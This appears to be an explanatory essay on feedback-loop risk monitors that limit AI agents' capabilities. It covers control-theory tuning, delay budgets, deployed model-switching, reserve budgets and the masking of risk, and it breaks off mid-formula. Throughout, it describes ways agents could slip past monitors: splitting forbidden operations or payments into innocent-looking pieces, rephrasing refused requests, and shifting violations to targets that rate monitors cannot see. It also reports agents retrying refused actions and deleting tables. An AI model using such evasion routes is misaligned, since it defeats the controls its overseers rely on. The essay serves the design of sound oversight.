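# Closed-loop risk monitors that adjust AI capability: delay, noise, manipulation and stability

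## How a risk signal can set what an AI system may do

A closed-loop risk monitor measures how risky an AI system's behaviour looks and automatically adjusts what the system may do. The adjustment changes the system's behaviour, which in turn affects the next measurement. For example, a monitor might reduce the number of actions a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own) may take each minute when its risk score rises. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) reports a median of 1.53 seconds between actions, or about 39 actions a minute, across five debugging runs of an agent built on a small model. Agents built on larger models tend to be slower. A limit of 40 actions a minute would therefore restrict the agent very little, so the example starts there. Its remaining numbers are hypothetical.

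The phrase "closed-loop AI" also has an unrelated meaning. The essay *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* uses it for an AI that modifies its own behaviour based on feedback, with no person in the training process.

### One turn of the loop

At first the agent edits only the files that its task concerns, and its score, on a scale from 0 to 100, sits at 10. Then it begins to change settings outside its own project. The monitor reads the log of the past minute and counts two points for every action of that kind, so a minute of 40 such actions gives a score of 80. This score is the risk signal. The controller, which is the rule that turns the risk signal into a capability limit, compares 80 with the level of 20 that the operator has chosen as acceptable. It applies a simple formula:

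limit = 40 − 0.25 × (score − 20), never above 40 or below 0.

The score is 60 points too high, so the controller lowers the limit by 15, to 25 actions a minute. The agent continues the same kind of work at the slower pace, and the next minute's score is 50. The controller then begins the second cycle of the loop by using that score to compute a new limit of 32.5.

Abdelzaher, Diao and colleagues illustrate the same parts with web servers in *Introduction to Control Theory And Its Application to Computing Systems*. An administrator wants to hold three servers at 66 percent utilisation, so that two could absorb the load if one failed. The controller reads the utilisation and adjusts the number of connections each server accepts. A virus scan or a burst of visitors is a disturbance, a change from outside that the loop must counteract. For the coding agent, a new and riskier task would be a disturbance,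 and a harmless command that the monitor mistakes for a dangerous one would be measurement noise.

### Fixed limits, permission checks and alarms

A fixed limit requires no measurement. Limiting the agent to ten actions a minute at all times would keep its score from ever passing 20, but would also slow its harmless work to a quarter of full speed. A one-time permission check takes a single measurement, and nothing the agent does afterwards changes the result. Repeating the check before every action can make it less reliable if a person has to approve each one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask every user by default before it ran a command or modified a file, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people came to approve such requests without paying close attention.

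When a monitor only alerts a person, the AI system's limits don't change until that person acts. The person also filters out false alarms, so the same monitor may need a different threshold if it changes the limits automatically. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a failure monitor on recorded runs of a coding agent. At a strict threshold, every alarm was correct, but the monitor caught only 11.3 percent of the failures. At a looser threshold, it caught 85.2 percent, and about one alarm in seven was false. The paper recommends the strict threshold for automatic intervention, such as resetting the agent, and the looser one for alerting an operator. A monitor set up for alerts will therefore restrict a good deal of harmless work if a designer lets it change the limits automatically without tightening the threshold.

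Deployed products already mix these arrangements. On Claude Code's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, an auto mode has replaced those prompts as the default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The newsletter *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code* adds that three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, halt the agent and bring back the manual prompt. Each block is a permission check, but the running count closes a loop because past readings can stop the agent from proceeding without asking.

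### Gain, delay and overshoot

The example works by negative feedback, in which a higher score lowers the limit and a lower limit brings the score back down. Positive feedback amplifies the change that started it. Suppose the throttled agent retried every refused action, and the monitor counted each retry as suspicious. The restriction would raise the score, the higher score would tighten the restriction, and the limit would fall to zero because of behaviour the loop itself had caused. The engineering society IEEE warns in its introduction to feedback that unintended positive feedback in a control loop causes instability.

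Positive feedback can also make a monitor more permissive. *RATION* (2026), a scheme for controlling an agent's tool calls, blocks any call that breaks an explicit rule. When the agent exceeds a softer behavioural threshold, the monitor holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and then multiplies that threshold by 1.5 so that it doesn't keep interrupting the agent at the same level of activity. Five interventions would raise the threshold to 7.6 times its starting value. An agent that changes course when prompted will never raise it that far, but an agent that persists is allowed more activity before each new intervention.

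The set point is the level the operator chose, here a score of 20. The gain is how much the controller changes the limit for each one-point change in the score, here a quarter of an action per minute.

Delay consists of detection delay, from the start of the risky behaviour to the monitor's alarm, and reaction delay, from the alarm to when the new limit takes effect. In the example, the monitor scores a whole minute at a time, so 40 risky actions go through before the limit changes. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) measures the time from detection to correction in agent steps and calls it control lag. When a loop changes the agent's pace, the same number of steps takes a different amount of time. Ten steps take 15 seconds at 40 actions a minute and a minute at 10. A theoretical analysis, *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026), adds the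 delays from sensing, reasoning and tool use into a single total that reduces the stability margin.

If the agent persists in its risky work and the gain is 0.25, the limit falls from 40 to 25, rises to 32.5, falls to 28.75, rises to 30.6 and gradually approaches 30. Overshoot is how far a quantity passes its intended level before the loop brings it back. Engineers commonly measure it from the level at which the quantity comes to rest, so here the limit overshot by five actions a minute when it fell to 25. The settling time is how long the quantity takes to come close to its resting level and stay there. If "close" means within two actions a minute, the settling time in this example is three minutes.

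Doubling the gain to 0.5 makes the limit oscillate between 10 and 40 for as long as the work lasts. A minute at full speed gives a score of 80, so the controller cuts the limit to 10. A minute at that pace gives a score of 20, which is the set point, so the controller restores full speed. The agent does the same kind of work throughout and doesn't cause the oscillation, which comes from responding strongly to an old reading.

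A textbook calls a system stable if bounded inputs always produce bounded outputs. The coding agent always passes that test, because its limit stays between 0 and 40 whatever the controller does. Abdelzaher and colleagues add a more useful requirement for computing systems: the output should converge, allowing for some random variation. By that standard, the loop with a gain of 0.25 is stable and the one with a gain of 0.5 is not. A stable loop can still settle at the wrong value. In an example from Abdelzaher and colleagues, the set point moves from 0 to 2. The output peaks at 3.95, then settles after nine time steps at 3, which is one unit too high. The peak overshoots that final value by 32 percent.

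### On/off and graded control

The simplest controller has two settings. For example, it might allow 40 actions a minute while the agent's score is at or below 20, and 5 a minute when the score is higher. A score of 21 brings the same restriction as a score of 90. During the risky work, the limit switches between 40 and 5 every minute, because the slower pace lowers the score to 10 and the controller lifts the restriction. A hysteresis band, which requires the score to fall well below the trigger before the restriction lifts, can reduce this switching. On/off control is easy to inspect, and it suits capabilities that have no halfway position, such as access to a payment tool.

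Graded control restricts the system more the further the score rises above the set point. The formula in the example is proportional control, the simplest graded rule, and its characteristic weakness is that the score settles above the set point. Here the limit settles at 30 actions a minute and the score at 60, three times the set point. The score cannot settle at the set point because the formula keeps the limit down only while the score is above it.

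Engineers usually get around this by adding terms. The standard design is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which Cerf and colleagues (2021) describe in *Sustaining Performance While Reducing Energy Consumption* as an equation with three parts. The proportional term responds to the present gap between the reading and the set point. The integral term adds up past gaps, so a small but persistent excess keeps tightening the limit until the excess is gone. The derivative term responds to how fast the gap is changing, which lets the controller tighten the limit while the score is still rising but also makes it react sharply to noise.

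An integral rule for the coding agent would subtract a quarter of the excess from the current limit every minute, whereas the proportional rule always starts from 40. The table shows the limit, in actions a minute, under each rule while the risky work continues. The score is always twice the limit.

| Minute | Proportional, gain 0.25 | Proportional, gain 0.5 | On/off | Integral, gain 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
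| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 40 | 40 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 28.8 | 10 | 5 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 30.6 | 40 | 40 | 11.9 |
| Later | settles at 30 | keeps swinging | keeps swinging | settles at 10 |

Only the integral rule brings the score to the set point of 20, but it is also the slowest to reach its final restriction. Until then, the agent keeps taking risky actions at well above the intended rate.

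Researchers have tried a rule of this form on real language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let an agent propose several actions and had weaker overseers score each one against a cautious default. A single number, the conservatism, sets how heavily the overseers' concern counts against an action. After each action the system updates it:

new conservatism = old conservatism + step size × (loss − target).

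The loss lies between 0 and 1 and records how bad the outcome was. The target is the set point and the step size is the gain. With a target of 0.1, a full violation raises the conservatism by 0.9 steps and a safe action lowers it by 0.1, so nine safe actions offset one violation and the changes balance when one action in ten is a violation. On modified coding tasks with a deliberately misaligned agent, the violation rate was close to the chosen target. This is good evidence, from a test environment, that an integral rule can hold an AI agent's average violation rate near a target. The accompanying theorem covers the long-run rate but not how violations cluster over time.

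### How computing came to use feedback

Operators of networks and data centres faced these choices long before anyone needed to restrain an AI agent. Engineers applied control theory to flow control on data networks and to new versions of TCP, the protocol that governs how fast computers send data over the internet. *What Does Control Theory Bring to Systems Research?*, by Zhu, Uysal and colleagues, lists web servers, caches and databases among the systems that benefited, and describes a growing interest in using control theory to manage power as energy costs rose. Control theory was attractive in each case because demand changes from minute to minute, and a fixed allocation has to be large enough for the peak, which wastes capacity the rest of the time.

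However, designers built many of these controllers by intuition. Zhu and colleagues observe that parameter values were often picked ad hoc, with no quantitative model of the system being controlled. They warn that a controller that ignores the delay in its sensors or actuators may destabilise the loop. In one case they describe, the measured quantity reached its target at two different processor allocations, so a controller could move back and forth between them. Abdelzaher and colleagues list "large oscillations" and slow adaptation among the usual results of ad hoc design. In 2005, Diao, Hellerstein and Parekh at IBM complained that the field lacked a fundamental understanding of how automated actions affect a system's behaviour, especially its stability.

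The remedy was to experiment on the system before choosing a gain. For an IBM mail server, engineers varied the permitted number of connected users and recorded how many requests were active. They found that each reading was roughly 0.43 times the previous reading plus 0.47 times the previous limit, with both measured from a normal operating point, and used that equation to design the controller. The equivalent for a coding agent would be to deliberately vary its action limit and record how the score responds.

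Kerrigan (2015), in *Feedback and Time are Essential for the Optimal Control of Computing Systems*, explains why studying the parts separately is not enough. Two systems can respond almost identically without feedback, yet a controller that works for one can make the other unstable by amplifying small differences between them. This matters for AI monitors because researchers often evaluate them on recorded transcripts, which do not change in response to an intervention. The monitor in *Automata from Agent Traces* made no false alarms on recorded data at its strict setting, but that result does not show how the agent and the monitor would behave once connected.

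### What is different about an AI system

A computer can measure its processor utilisation directly, but it can't measure risk that way. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define risk as expected harm, the sum over possible outcomes of each outcome's probability multiplied by its severity. A monitor can't observe either factor directly while the system runs, so it has to infer both from behaviour. Banerjee and Raju note that most existing monitors only raise an alarm, and they propose a design that uses the inferred risk to adjust the system's use of data, hardware and models. The design is so far supported by theorems and an illustrative example. Because the risk is inferred, a well-tuned loop can hold the coding agent's score at 20 while the actual risk is higher or lower than that score indicates. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, respond to the same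 difficulty by letting an agent act only when its safety capacity exceeds the estimated risk by a margin.

An AI system may also respond to the restriction itself. Anthropic reports that when its classifier blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user, which is what a designer would want. But an agent could also split a forbidden operation into innocent-looking pieces, or do more with each action when the number of actions is limited. A score based on counting actions would fall in both cases. *RAudit* (2026), which uses a PID controller to audit the reasoning of language models, describes classical control theory as only an approximation here. That theory assumes a system whose response is proportional to its input and stays the same over time, and a language model agent meets neither condition.

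Even an agent that does not adapt can appear to improve when a loop slows it down. Modgil studied a monitor that accumulates signs of trouble and lets them fade with a half-life of 150 seconds. The study replayed the same 20 recorded coding sessions with different pauses between actions. With one-second pauses, all 20 sessions crossed the alarm threshold and stayed above it. With 30-second pauses only five crossed it, and with one-minute pauses only one did. If such a monitor cut the coding agent from 40 actions a minute to two, the slower pace alone would probably bring the agent's score below the threshold, and the controller would restore full speed even though its behavior had not changed. A version of the monitor that counted evidence per action instead of over time gave the same alarms at every pace, which makes it the safer choice for any loop that limits speed.

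Finally, a server that overheats for a minute can cool down in the next, but when an agent deletes a database or sends a payment, the supervising software cannot undo the action on its own, as *Insuring Every Action* (2026) points out. Meeting a target on average over a thousand actions therefore offers little protection if one of them is an action the software cannot undo.

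## Choosing what to measure and what to limit

The coding agent's loop limits the number of actions per minute. A loop can also adjust the compute or spending budget, the tools the agent may use, the point at which a person must approve an action, or the model that does the work. These limits differ in how soon they take effect, how much harmless work they disrupt and which harms they leave possible.

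| Capability limit | When it takes effect | Main side effect | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action rate | At the next action | All work slows down, harmless or not | Any single destructive action |
| Compute or spending budget | When the next action costs more than what remains | Long tasks stop halfway | Damage that costs little to cause |
| Tool permissions | At the next use of the tool | Tasks that need the tool fail | Damage through the remaining tools |
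| Human approval | At the next action, which then waits for a person | Queues and careless approvals | Whatever the person wrongly approves |
| Weaker model | At the next request | Worse answers to harmless requests | Anything the weaker model can do |

### What each limit can prevent

A rate limit is easy to build and applies to everything the agent does, but it offers little protection against rare disasters. Suppose one action in every thousand destroys something permanently. The chance of at least one such action within an hour is 91 percent at 40 actions a minute and 45 percent at 10 a minute. But a task that needs 600 actions carries the same 45 percent risk whether the agent takes 15 minutes at the faster pace or an hour at the slower one. The benefit of the slower pace is that other controls have more time to act.

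Tool permissions can rule out a harm completely if no other tool lets the agent cause it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two such settings for its coding agent, Codex. The sandbox mode determines what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must ask a person first. By default, the sandbox disables network access and confines file edits to the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). If a command fails inside the sandbox, the user can approve running it outside. A risk monitor could adjust either setting. A stricter approval policy still lets the agent finish its task with a person's help, whereas a stricter sandbox makes some tasks impossible.

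*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) describes mathematically how controls differ. The work is theoretical and its numbers are illustrative. If harmful actions occur at a rate λ and a reviewer intercepts a share c of them, the remaining rate is (1 − c)λ. A reviewer who catches 90 percent therefore lets through one harmful action in ten, which does its full damage. Rolling back changes reduces the damage only where it is reversible. Removing the dangerous capability before the agent starts caps the size of the damage.

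Nagaraj and Lee conclude that no control applied while the agent runs can lower the probability of an irreversible event, because they assume such controls don't affect how often these events occur. A rate limit does affect how often they occur, at least per hour, as in the example above. So does a hard gate that checks an action before it executes, such as a trading limit enforced before an order goes out, which Nagaraj and Lee count as prevention. Their result is best read as showing that monitors can't lower this probability if they respond only after the action has happened.

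Human approval before an action doesn't depend on a quick reaction, because the action waits for the person. The objection, often made, that people are too slow for AI agents is a good argument against relying on alerts. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites a case, documented by the security firm CrowdStrike, in which an attacker moved from one machine to another in 27 seconds, and argues that a person can't notice, evaluate, escalate and act in that time. The difficulty with approval is the amount of human time it requires. If one action in ten needs approval and each decision takes 30 seconds, an agent working at 40 actions a minute creates two minutes of reviewing for every minute of its own work. If a loop responds to a high risk score by asking for more approvals, the agent will soon sit idle or, as Anthropic found with Claude Code, the person will approve requests without paying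 close attention.

### Model switching at OpenAI and Anthropic

Switching to a weaker model takes effect at the next request and lets the user keep working. It is also the limit with the clearest record of use in deployed AI systems.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as the first model it treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity, a level at which a model could remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced that automated classifiers would look for signs of suspicious activity. According to the blog post *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a flagged request went to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cyber work. After repeated flags, all of the account's requests went there. The restriction lasted until it expired or the user resolved the flags through Trusted Access, OpenAI's programme for verifying people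 who do security work.

It is unclear how much harm this switch could prevent. OpenAI found that GPT-5.3-Codex did no better on professional hacking exercises than GPT-5.2-Codex, a close relative of the fallback model. On a benchmark of web vulnerabilities, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 percent. GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of the High level because it was less consistent over whole operations, so rerouting a request would probably have hindered a long, automated attack more than a single exploit.

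OpenAI warned at launch that the classifiers might affect legitimate developers while it calibrated them, and users soon reported that they had. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a paying Codex user shared a log from 12 February that shows GPT-5.2 answering. The user had noticed that the agent was slower and felt different, but only discovered the switch after turning on logging. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, another user complained about false triggers and having to verify their identity to get the model back. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* mentions dozens of similar reports on the Codex project's GitHub page. These individual complaints can't be used to estimate what share of flags were wrong, but they do show that users may not know there is a restriction to appeal. By the end of April, according to the same blog post, Codex displayed a notice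 when it rerouted a request.

In June 2026 OpenAI described a different response for GPT-5.6. An additional automated check, which can delay or withhold the answer, runs when the content of a request or response looks risky, or when an account has recently made many cybersecurity or biology requests that the system flags as potentially risky. In the second case the check may apply to every request the account makes to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. The user can choose to retry with a faster, weaker model that doesn't use the check, but OpenAI doesn't switch models without telling the user.

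These account-level checks end once recent activity no longer meets the criteria and a temporary period has passed. New activity that looks risky extends the period. That is reasonable for someone who is probing the system, but a security professional whose ordinary work the classifier flags as risky could stay restricted for as long as the work continues. Trusted Access is the intended remedy, though approval isn't automatic.

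OpenAI uses a much blunter limit for the specialist models it sells through its API. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI can temporarily withdraw access to the model when suspicious activity passes a threshold. Customers can appeal if they need access restored before a seven-day period ends. If the customer attaches a separate identifier to each of its users, OpenAI can restrict one user after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access, because a limit can't target one user if the monitor can't tell users apart.

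Anthropic's system for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 can switch models within a single conversation. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, classifiers check each request along with everything else the model reads, including files, search results and memory, so content the user never typed can cause a switch. Flagged cybersecurity requests go to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 also falls back to Opus 5 for certain biology requests and for a small set of tasks in developing advanced language models. The system blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning instead of sending them to a fallback model.

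After a switch, the weaker model answers for the rest of the conversation unless the user selects the stronger one again, which they may do at any time. The user whose request caused the restriction can therefore lift it. The classifiers keep checking requests after the user returns to the stronger model. Without these checks, letting the user lift the restriction would be a serious weakness. Anthropic warns that the conversation may fall back again if it still contains the original request, and says that editing the earlier message often helps. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

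Neither company gives an error rate in these descriptions. OpenAI expects its interface checks to affect only a small portion of traffic. Anthropic says only that, as of September 2026, its false positive rates were lowest for biology, the development of advanced language models and the extraction of reasoning, so the rate for its cybersecurity classifier must be higher. When it refuses a request before any output appears, it charges for the request only if it falls in one of those three categories. A designer can copy the structure of these loops, but will have to measure how much legitimate work they restrict.

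### Graduated containment and reserve budgets

Switching between two models allows only one level of restriction. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes four increasingly strict levels for AI agents. At the first level, the agent keeps working while the system collects more information and asks a person to check high-risk decisions. At the second, the agent may finish its current task but can't make new plans or change its goals until someone has reviewed it. The third level removes certain tools or replaces them with safer versions, such as read-only access to a database. At the fourth, the agent moves into an isolated environment where its tools return realistic but simulated responses.

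Intermediate levels are needed because stopping an agent can itself cause harm. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the system shuts down a trading agent halfway through a transaction, leaving the firm exposed to losses that the second half would have covered. They also place each agent in one of four tiers, using a score based on its autonomy, adaptability and memory, and restrict agents in higher tiers more harshly for the same violation.

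MI9's test results are much more encouraging for detection than for control. Across 1,033 synthetic scenarios, MI9 detected 99.8 percent of violations but blocked only 57.8 percent of attempts while they were happening. Two combinations of existing tools detected 94.0 and 68.5 percent, and blocked 11.6 and 2.0 percent. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs and graded the results. No live agent took part, so the test doesn't show how an agent would behave after a restriction. The reported false positive rate is a share of all detections, not of all harmless behaviour, so it can't be used to estimate how often MI9 would interrupt innocent work.

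Budgets allow finer adjustment than a ladder, but a budget for compute has an obvious gap, because deleting a database takes almost no computing power. *Insuring Every Action* addresses this by charging each action for the damage it might do. The agent submits a proposal, and the software sorts it into one of seven classes and calculates a reserve, which is a cautious estimate of the possible loss. If the reserve fits within the remaining budget, the software deducts it and executes the action. Otherwise it carries out a safer substitute:

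| Class of action | What happens when the budget is too small |
|---|---|
| Reading data, adding data, small payments | These always run and use none of this budget |
| Changing existing data | A trial run records what would have changed |
| Destroying data | The log records the proposal |
| Large payments | A draft waits for human approval |
| Commitments to outsiders, such as emails | A person takes over the decision |

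The deduction stays even if the action turns out to be harmless, so the budget can only shrink during a task. This loop therefore can't oscillate, but it can stop legitimate work.

The paper tested the scheme by replaying 360 recorded sequences of database actions at different budgets. Up to a budget of 5,500, the scheme allowed no actions that caused loss. From 5,750 to 6,250, it allowed some changes to existing data but no destruction. At 6,500, 53 percent of the sequences destroyed data and the average loss rose to about the level without any control, because deleting a table required a reserve of roughly 6,400. About three quarters of the loss, and all of the destruction, appeared in that one step between 6,250 and 6,500, so raising a budget gradually does not ensure that risk rises gradually. For an action that must never happen, removing the permission is safer than relying on the reserve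 requirement to block it.

A live test supported the same conclusion. Three language models each attempted two database tasks five times. With a budget of 500, the scheme prevented the entire loss in all 30 runs. With a budget of 6,500, two of the models deleted an important table in all five runs of the task that involved it, and the third deleted it in two of five.

Splitting a large payment into smaller ones can also get around a budget. In one stress test, a $500 refund needed a reserve of 675, so a budget of 500 blocked it. Ten $50 coupons gave away the same $500 but needed no reserve, because each counted as a small payment. The revised rule adds up payments to the same customer within a period and sets the reserve at 1.5 × (total − 50). The ten coupons now also need a reserve of 675, and the software checks the full amount before it releases the first one.

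### How a successful restriction hides the risk

All of these limits depend on a reading that they can also distort. Suppose one coding agent works at the full 40 actions a minute and a quarter of its actions are risky, while another takes only risky actions but an integral controller has cut it to 10 a minute. Both take ten risky actions a minute, so at two points per risky action both score 20. The score doesn't distinguish an agent that is behaving acceptably from a much more dangerous one that the controller has slowed. If an operator looked only at the score and restored full speed, the second agent's score would rise to 80.

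This is the masking problem: a loop that holds risk down also removes the evidence that there is anything to hold down. The solution that Nagaraj and Lee propose is to measure what the agent attempts before any gate or limit acts on it. In simplified form, their model has two equations:

attempt = normal activity + violation

effect on measured risk = attempt − what the controller holds back

If the controller holds back exactly as much as the violation adds, the measured risk stays at its normal level, so a monitor that reads only outcomes detects nothing. A record of attempts still contains the whole violation. For an AI agent, that record would consist of the calls it tried to make, the edits it proposed or the orders it drafted. Nagaraj and Lee call this the intent channel, although it records attempted actions, not intentions. It is also faster, because an attempt appears in the record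 before its consequences do.

An agent that waits for each action to finish before proposing the next will make fewer attempts when the loop slows it down, so counting risky attempts per minute masks risk in the same way as the original score. The share of attempts that are risky avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on speed. In the example, it stays at 25 percent for the first agent and 100 percent for the second.

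Outcomes are also worth measuring. A command that looks harmless can do damage because of something the monitor doesn't know about, and that damage shows up only in the outcome.

### Violations that appear at once, late or never

Recording attempts helps only if the record contains the right details. Nagaraj and Lee divide violations into three classes by what the whole set of monitors can detect. They represent a violation as a direction v, the combination of risks that it increases. The matrix Hₐ describes what the monitors of attempts can read, Hₓ describes what the monitors of outcomes can read, and A describes how the different kinds of risk affect one another and return to normal over time.

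| Class | Condition | Example for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable at once | Hₐv ≠ 0 | The agent proposes more deletions, and a monitor counts them |
| Detectable late | Hₐv = 0, but HₓAⁿv ≠ 0 for some n ≥ 0 | The agent deletes more important files, and a monitor later counts the failures that result |
| Never detectable | Hₐv = 0, and HₓAⁿv = 0 for every n ≥ 0 | The agent deletes more important files, and no monitored quantity changes |

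In the middle class, n is the smallest number of steps by which the violation has to spread from one kind of risk to another before a monitor can detect it. At first, the difference between a violating agent and a normal one grows in proportion to tⁿ⁺¹, where t is the time since the violation began. If the monitor reads the affected risk directly, n is 0 and the difference grows at a constant rate. If the violation has to pass through one other kind of risk first, the difference grows with the square of time, so at half the elapsed time it is only a quarter as large. These late signals come from outcomes, so a controller that successfully limits the outcomes will also hide the signals, and a violation that was detectable late may become undetectable in practice once the loop is running.

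Nagaraj and Lee illustrate the last class with a coding agent whose monitors all read the rate of destructive operations but not their targets. The agent shifts these operations from a scratch branch, where mistakes don't matter, to the main branch, without changing their rate. No number of rate monitors, however precise or frequent their readings, will detect the shift unless it affects something else that a monitor reads, but a single monitor that reads targets would detect it.

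Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of a simple system with two kinds of risk produced all three patterns, including a violation that left the estimated probability of trouble unchanged throughout. This confirms the algebra but can't show how many violations by real agents fall into each class. They describe fitting the model to real systems as an open problem.

In a stress test in *Insuring Every Action*, a tool for sending raw database commands carried an instruction to delete a table. Both versions of the software recorded the attempt, but the first classified it only by the tool. It therefore treated the deletion as an ordinary external commitment with a reserve of 230, which the budget of 500 covered, and allowed it. The later version read the command inside the call, applied the correct reserve of 1,000 for a destructive action, and blocked the deletion.

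Adding monitors also helps less than one might expect when they share a source of error. Suppose each monitor's error has variance σ² and any two monitors' errors have correlation r. Averaging N of them gives a variance of

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N).

If the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five monitors reduces the error variance by 40 percent, and adding more can never reduce it by more than half. Monitors that all read the same audit log are an extreme case, because falsifying that log can make all their readings wrong. A second monitor is more useful if it reads something different, such as network traffic or the state of the files.

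### Whether blocking changes what an agent attempts

The case for measuring attempts depends on the assumption that the controller doesn't influence them. Nagaraj and Lee's model builds in this assumption, since its equation for attempts contains no term for the controller. There are good reasons to doubt it when an agent learns that the system has blocked its action.

*Insuring Every Action* comes closest to a direct measurement. It counts how many further costly actions each model proposed after first being refused, and the averages ranged from 1.0 to 2.4. When the task was to remove a table, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 2.0 further proposals and GPT-4.1 mini averaged 1.0. When the task was to clean up old rows, the order reversed, with 1.2 for GPT-5.4 mini and 2.4 for GPT-4.1 mini. With only five runs for each combination, the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the reversal is suggestive at most.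 The paper also sets the count to zero for agents that were never refused, which leaves no baseline for comparison. The count therefore shows that agents keep proposing costly actions after a refusal, but not how many of those proposals the refusal caused.

Other evidence also suggests that what an agent attempts depends on what it encounters. OpenAI observed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits that the user had made during the task. In response, it trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. If a user's edit can change what an agent attempts, a refusal probably can too. Anthropic's report that Claude usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user after a block supports this inference.

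In deployed model-switching systems, Anthropic suggests that users edit their message before trying again, and OpenAI advises them to narrow the request and leave out unnecessary detail about exploits or biological procedures. This is sensible advice for legitimate users, but it means the monitor then measures requests that the restriction has already influenced. A fall in flagged requests could mean that the user has dropped a risky project or has learned to describe it differently.

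As a result, the count of risky attempts can rise or fall without any change in how dangerous the agent is. It rises if the agent repeats refused actions, and falls if the agent rephrases them or splits them up.

Attempts are still a better basis for control than outcomes alone, because the loop inherently masks outcomes, whereas its effect on attempts varies with the agent and the task. A designer can also reduce that effect. Attempts made before the first refusal are not influenced by it, so they are worth recording separately. Grouping proposals by the result they would produce, as the revised refund rule does, keeps repetition and splitting from distorting the count.

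A designer could measure the remaining effect by giving the same agent the same tasks in an isolated environment. The designer would refuse risky actions in half of the runs, return simulated successes in the other half, and compare what the agent attempts next. Without this comparison, a drop in risky attempts after a restriction is weak evidence that the agent has become safer.

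## Checking whether the loop can act in time

A loop can measure the right thing and adjust the right limit but still act too late to prevent harm. Whether it acts in time depends on the detection delay, the reaction delay and the escape time, which is how long risky behaviour takes to cross the safety limit if nothing stops it. A designer can measure both delays before deployment, but the escape time is harder to establish because it depends on what the AI system does.

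### The delay budget

A delay budget lists every wait between the start of risky behaviour and the first action under the new limit.

| Source of delay | What to time |
|---|---|
| Sampling interval | The gap between consecutive readings, including the longest gap |
| Evidence gathering | From the request for logs or file contents to the complete response |
| Model inference | From the arrival of the evidence to the monitor's verdict, with inputs of realistic length |
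| Queues | How long each item waits before processing starts, at peak load |
| Human review | From the alert to the person's decision, including nights and weekends |
| Enforcement | From the decision to the first action that the new limit governs |

Averages can hide the slow cases that matter, so a designer should also record the slowest one percent of delays in each part of the loop. The parts are rarely all at their slowest in the same run, so adding these delays together overstates the total. The designer should therefore also time the whole loop by running a harmless imitation of a risky action in a test environment and recording when the restriction takes effect.

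These waits can differ by orders of magnitude. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) describes an executor, a program that decides whether changes an AI planner proposes to a mobile network may go ahead. In simulations, the median decision took 3 milliseconds when the executor used only local information and 1.8 seconds when it had to gather evidence from elsewhere. About 81 percent of requests needed that evidence, so speeding up the local check would have saved almost no time.

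At the slow end, IT Brief Australia reports that, as of March 2026, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed interactions within 30 minutes of their completion and then alerted a team. A risky action at the start of a two-hour session could therefore go unreviewed for two and a half hours. That delay may be acceptable for investigating misconduct, but it is too long for a loop to stop the session in which the misconduct happened.

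When an agent's pace varies, it helps to count detection delay in the agent's steps as well as in seconds. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measures delay in steps, using 9,429 coding-agent transcripts generated with language models from 127 patterns of security incident. Each transcript of a rogue agent is labelled with the step at which the agent first goes wrong. The paper's Intervention Gap is the average number of steps from that point to the alarm. Its Early Intervention Rate is the share of detected cases in which the alarm comes at that step or within the next three.

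A monitor with 847 pattern-matching rules flagged 86 percent of the rogue runs, but only 23 percent of those alarms fell within the window, compared with 24 percent for alarms at random times. So only about one rogue run in five received a timely alarm. Over three quarters of the monitor's alarms came before the agent had done anything wrong. These early alarms might prevent harm by luck, but the same rules would probably restrict harmless agents about as readily.

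The Intervention Gap counts early alarms as negative, so its average can hide late ones. For example, an alarm five steps early and another five steps late average to zero. At 40 actions a minute, three steps last only 4.5 seconds, which is enough time for an automatic controller but not for a person.

### The timing condition

Nagaraj and Lee derive a simple condition for a loop to act in time:

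detection delay + reaction delay < escape time.

The escape time is the distance between normal behaviour and the safety limit, divided by the speed at which the violation closes that distance. If a trading agent normally operates 2 units below its leverage limit and a violation raises its leverage by 0.1 units a second, the escape time is 20 seconds.

For the detection delay, they use a standard result from the statistics of detecting sudden changes:

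expected detection delay = Δ × (1/2 + log(1/α) / D).

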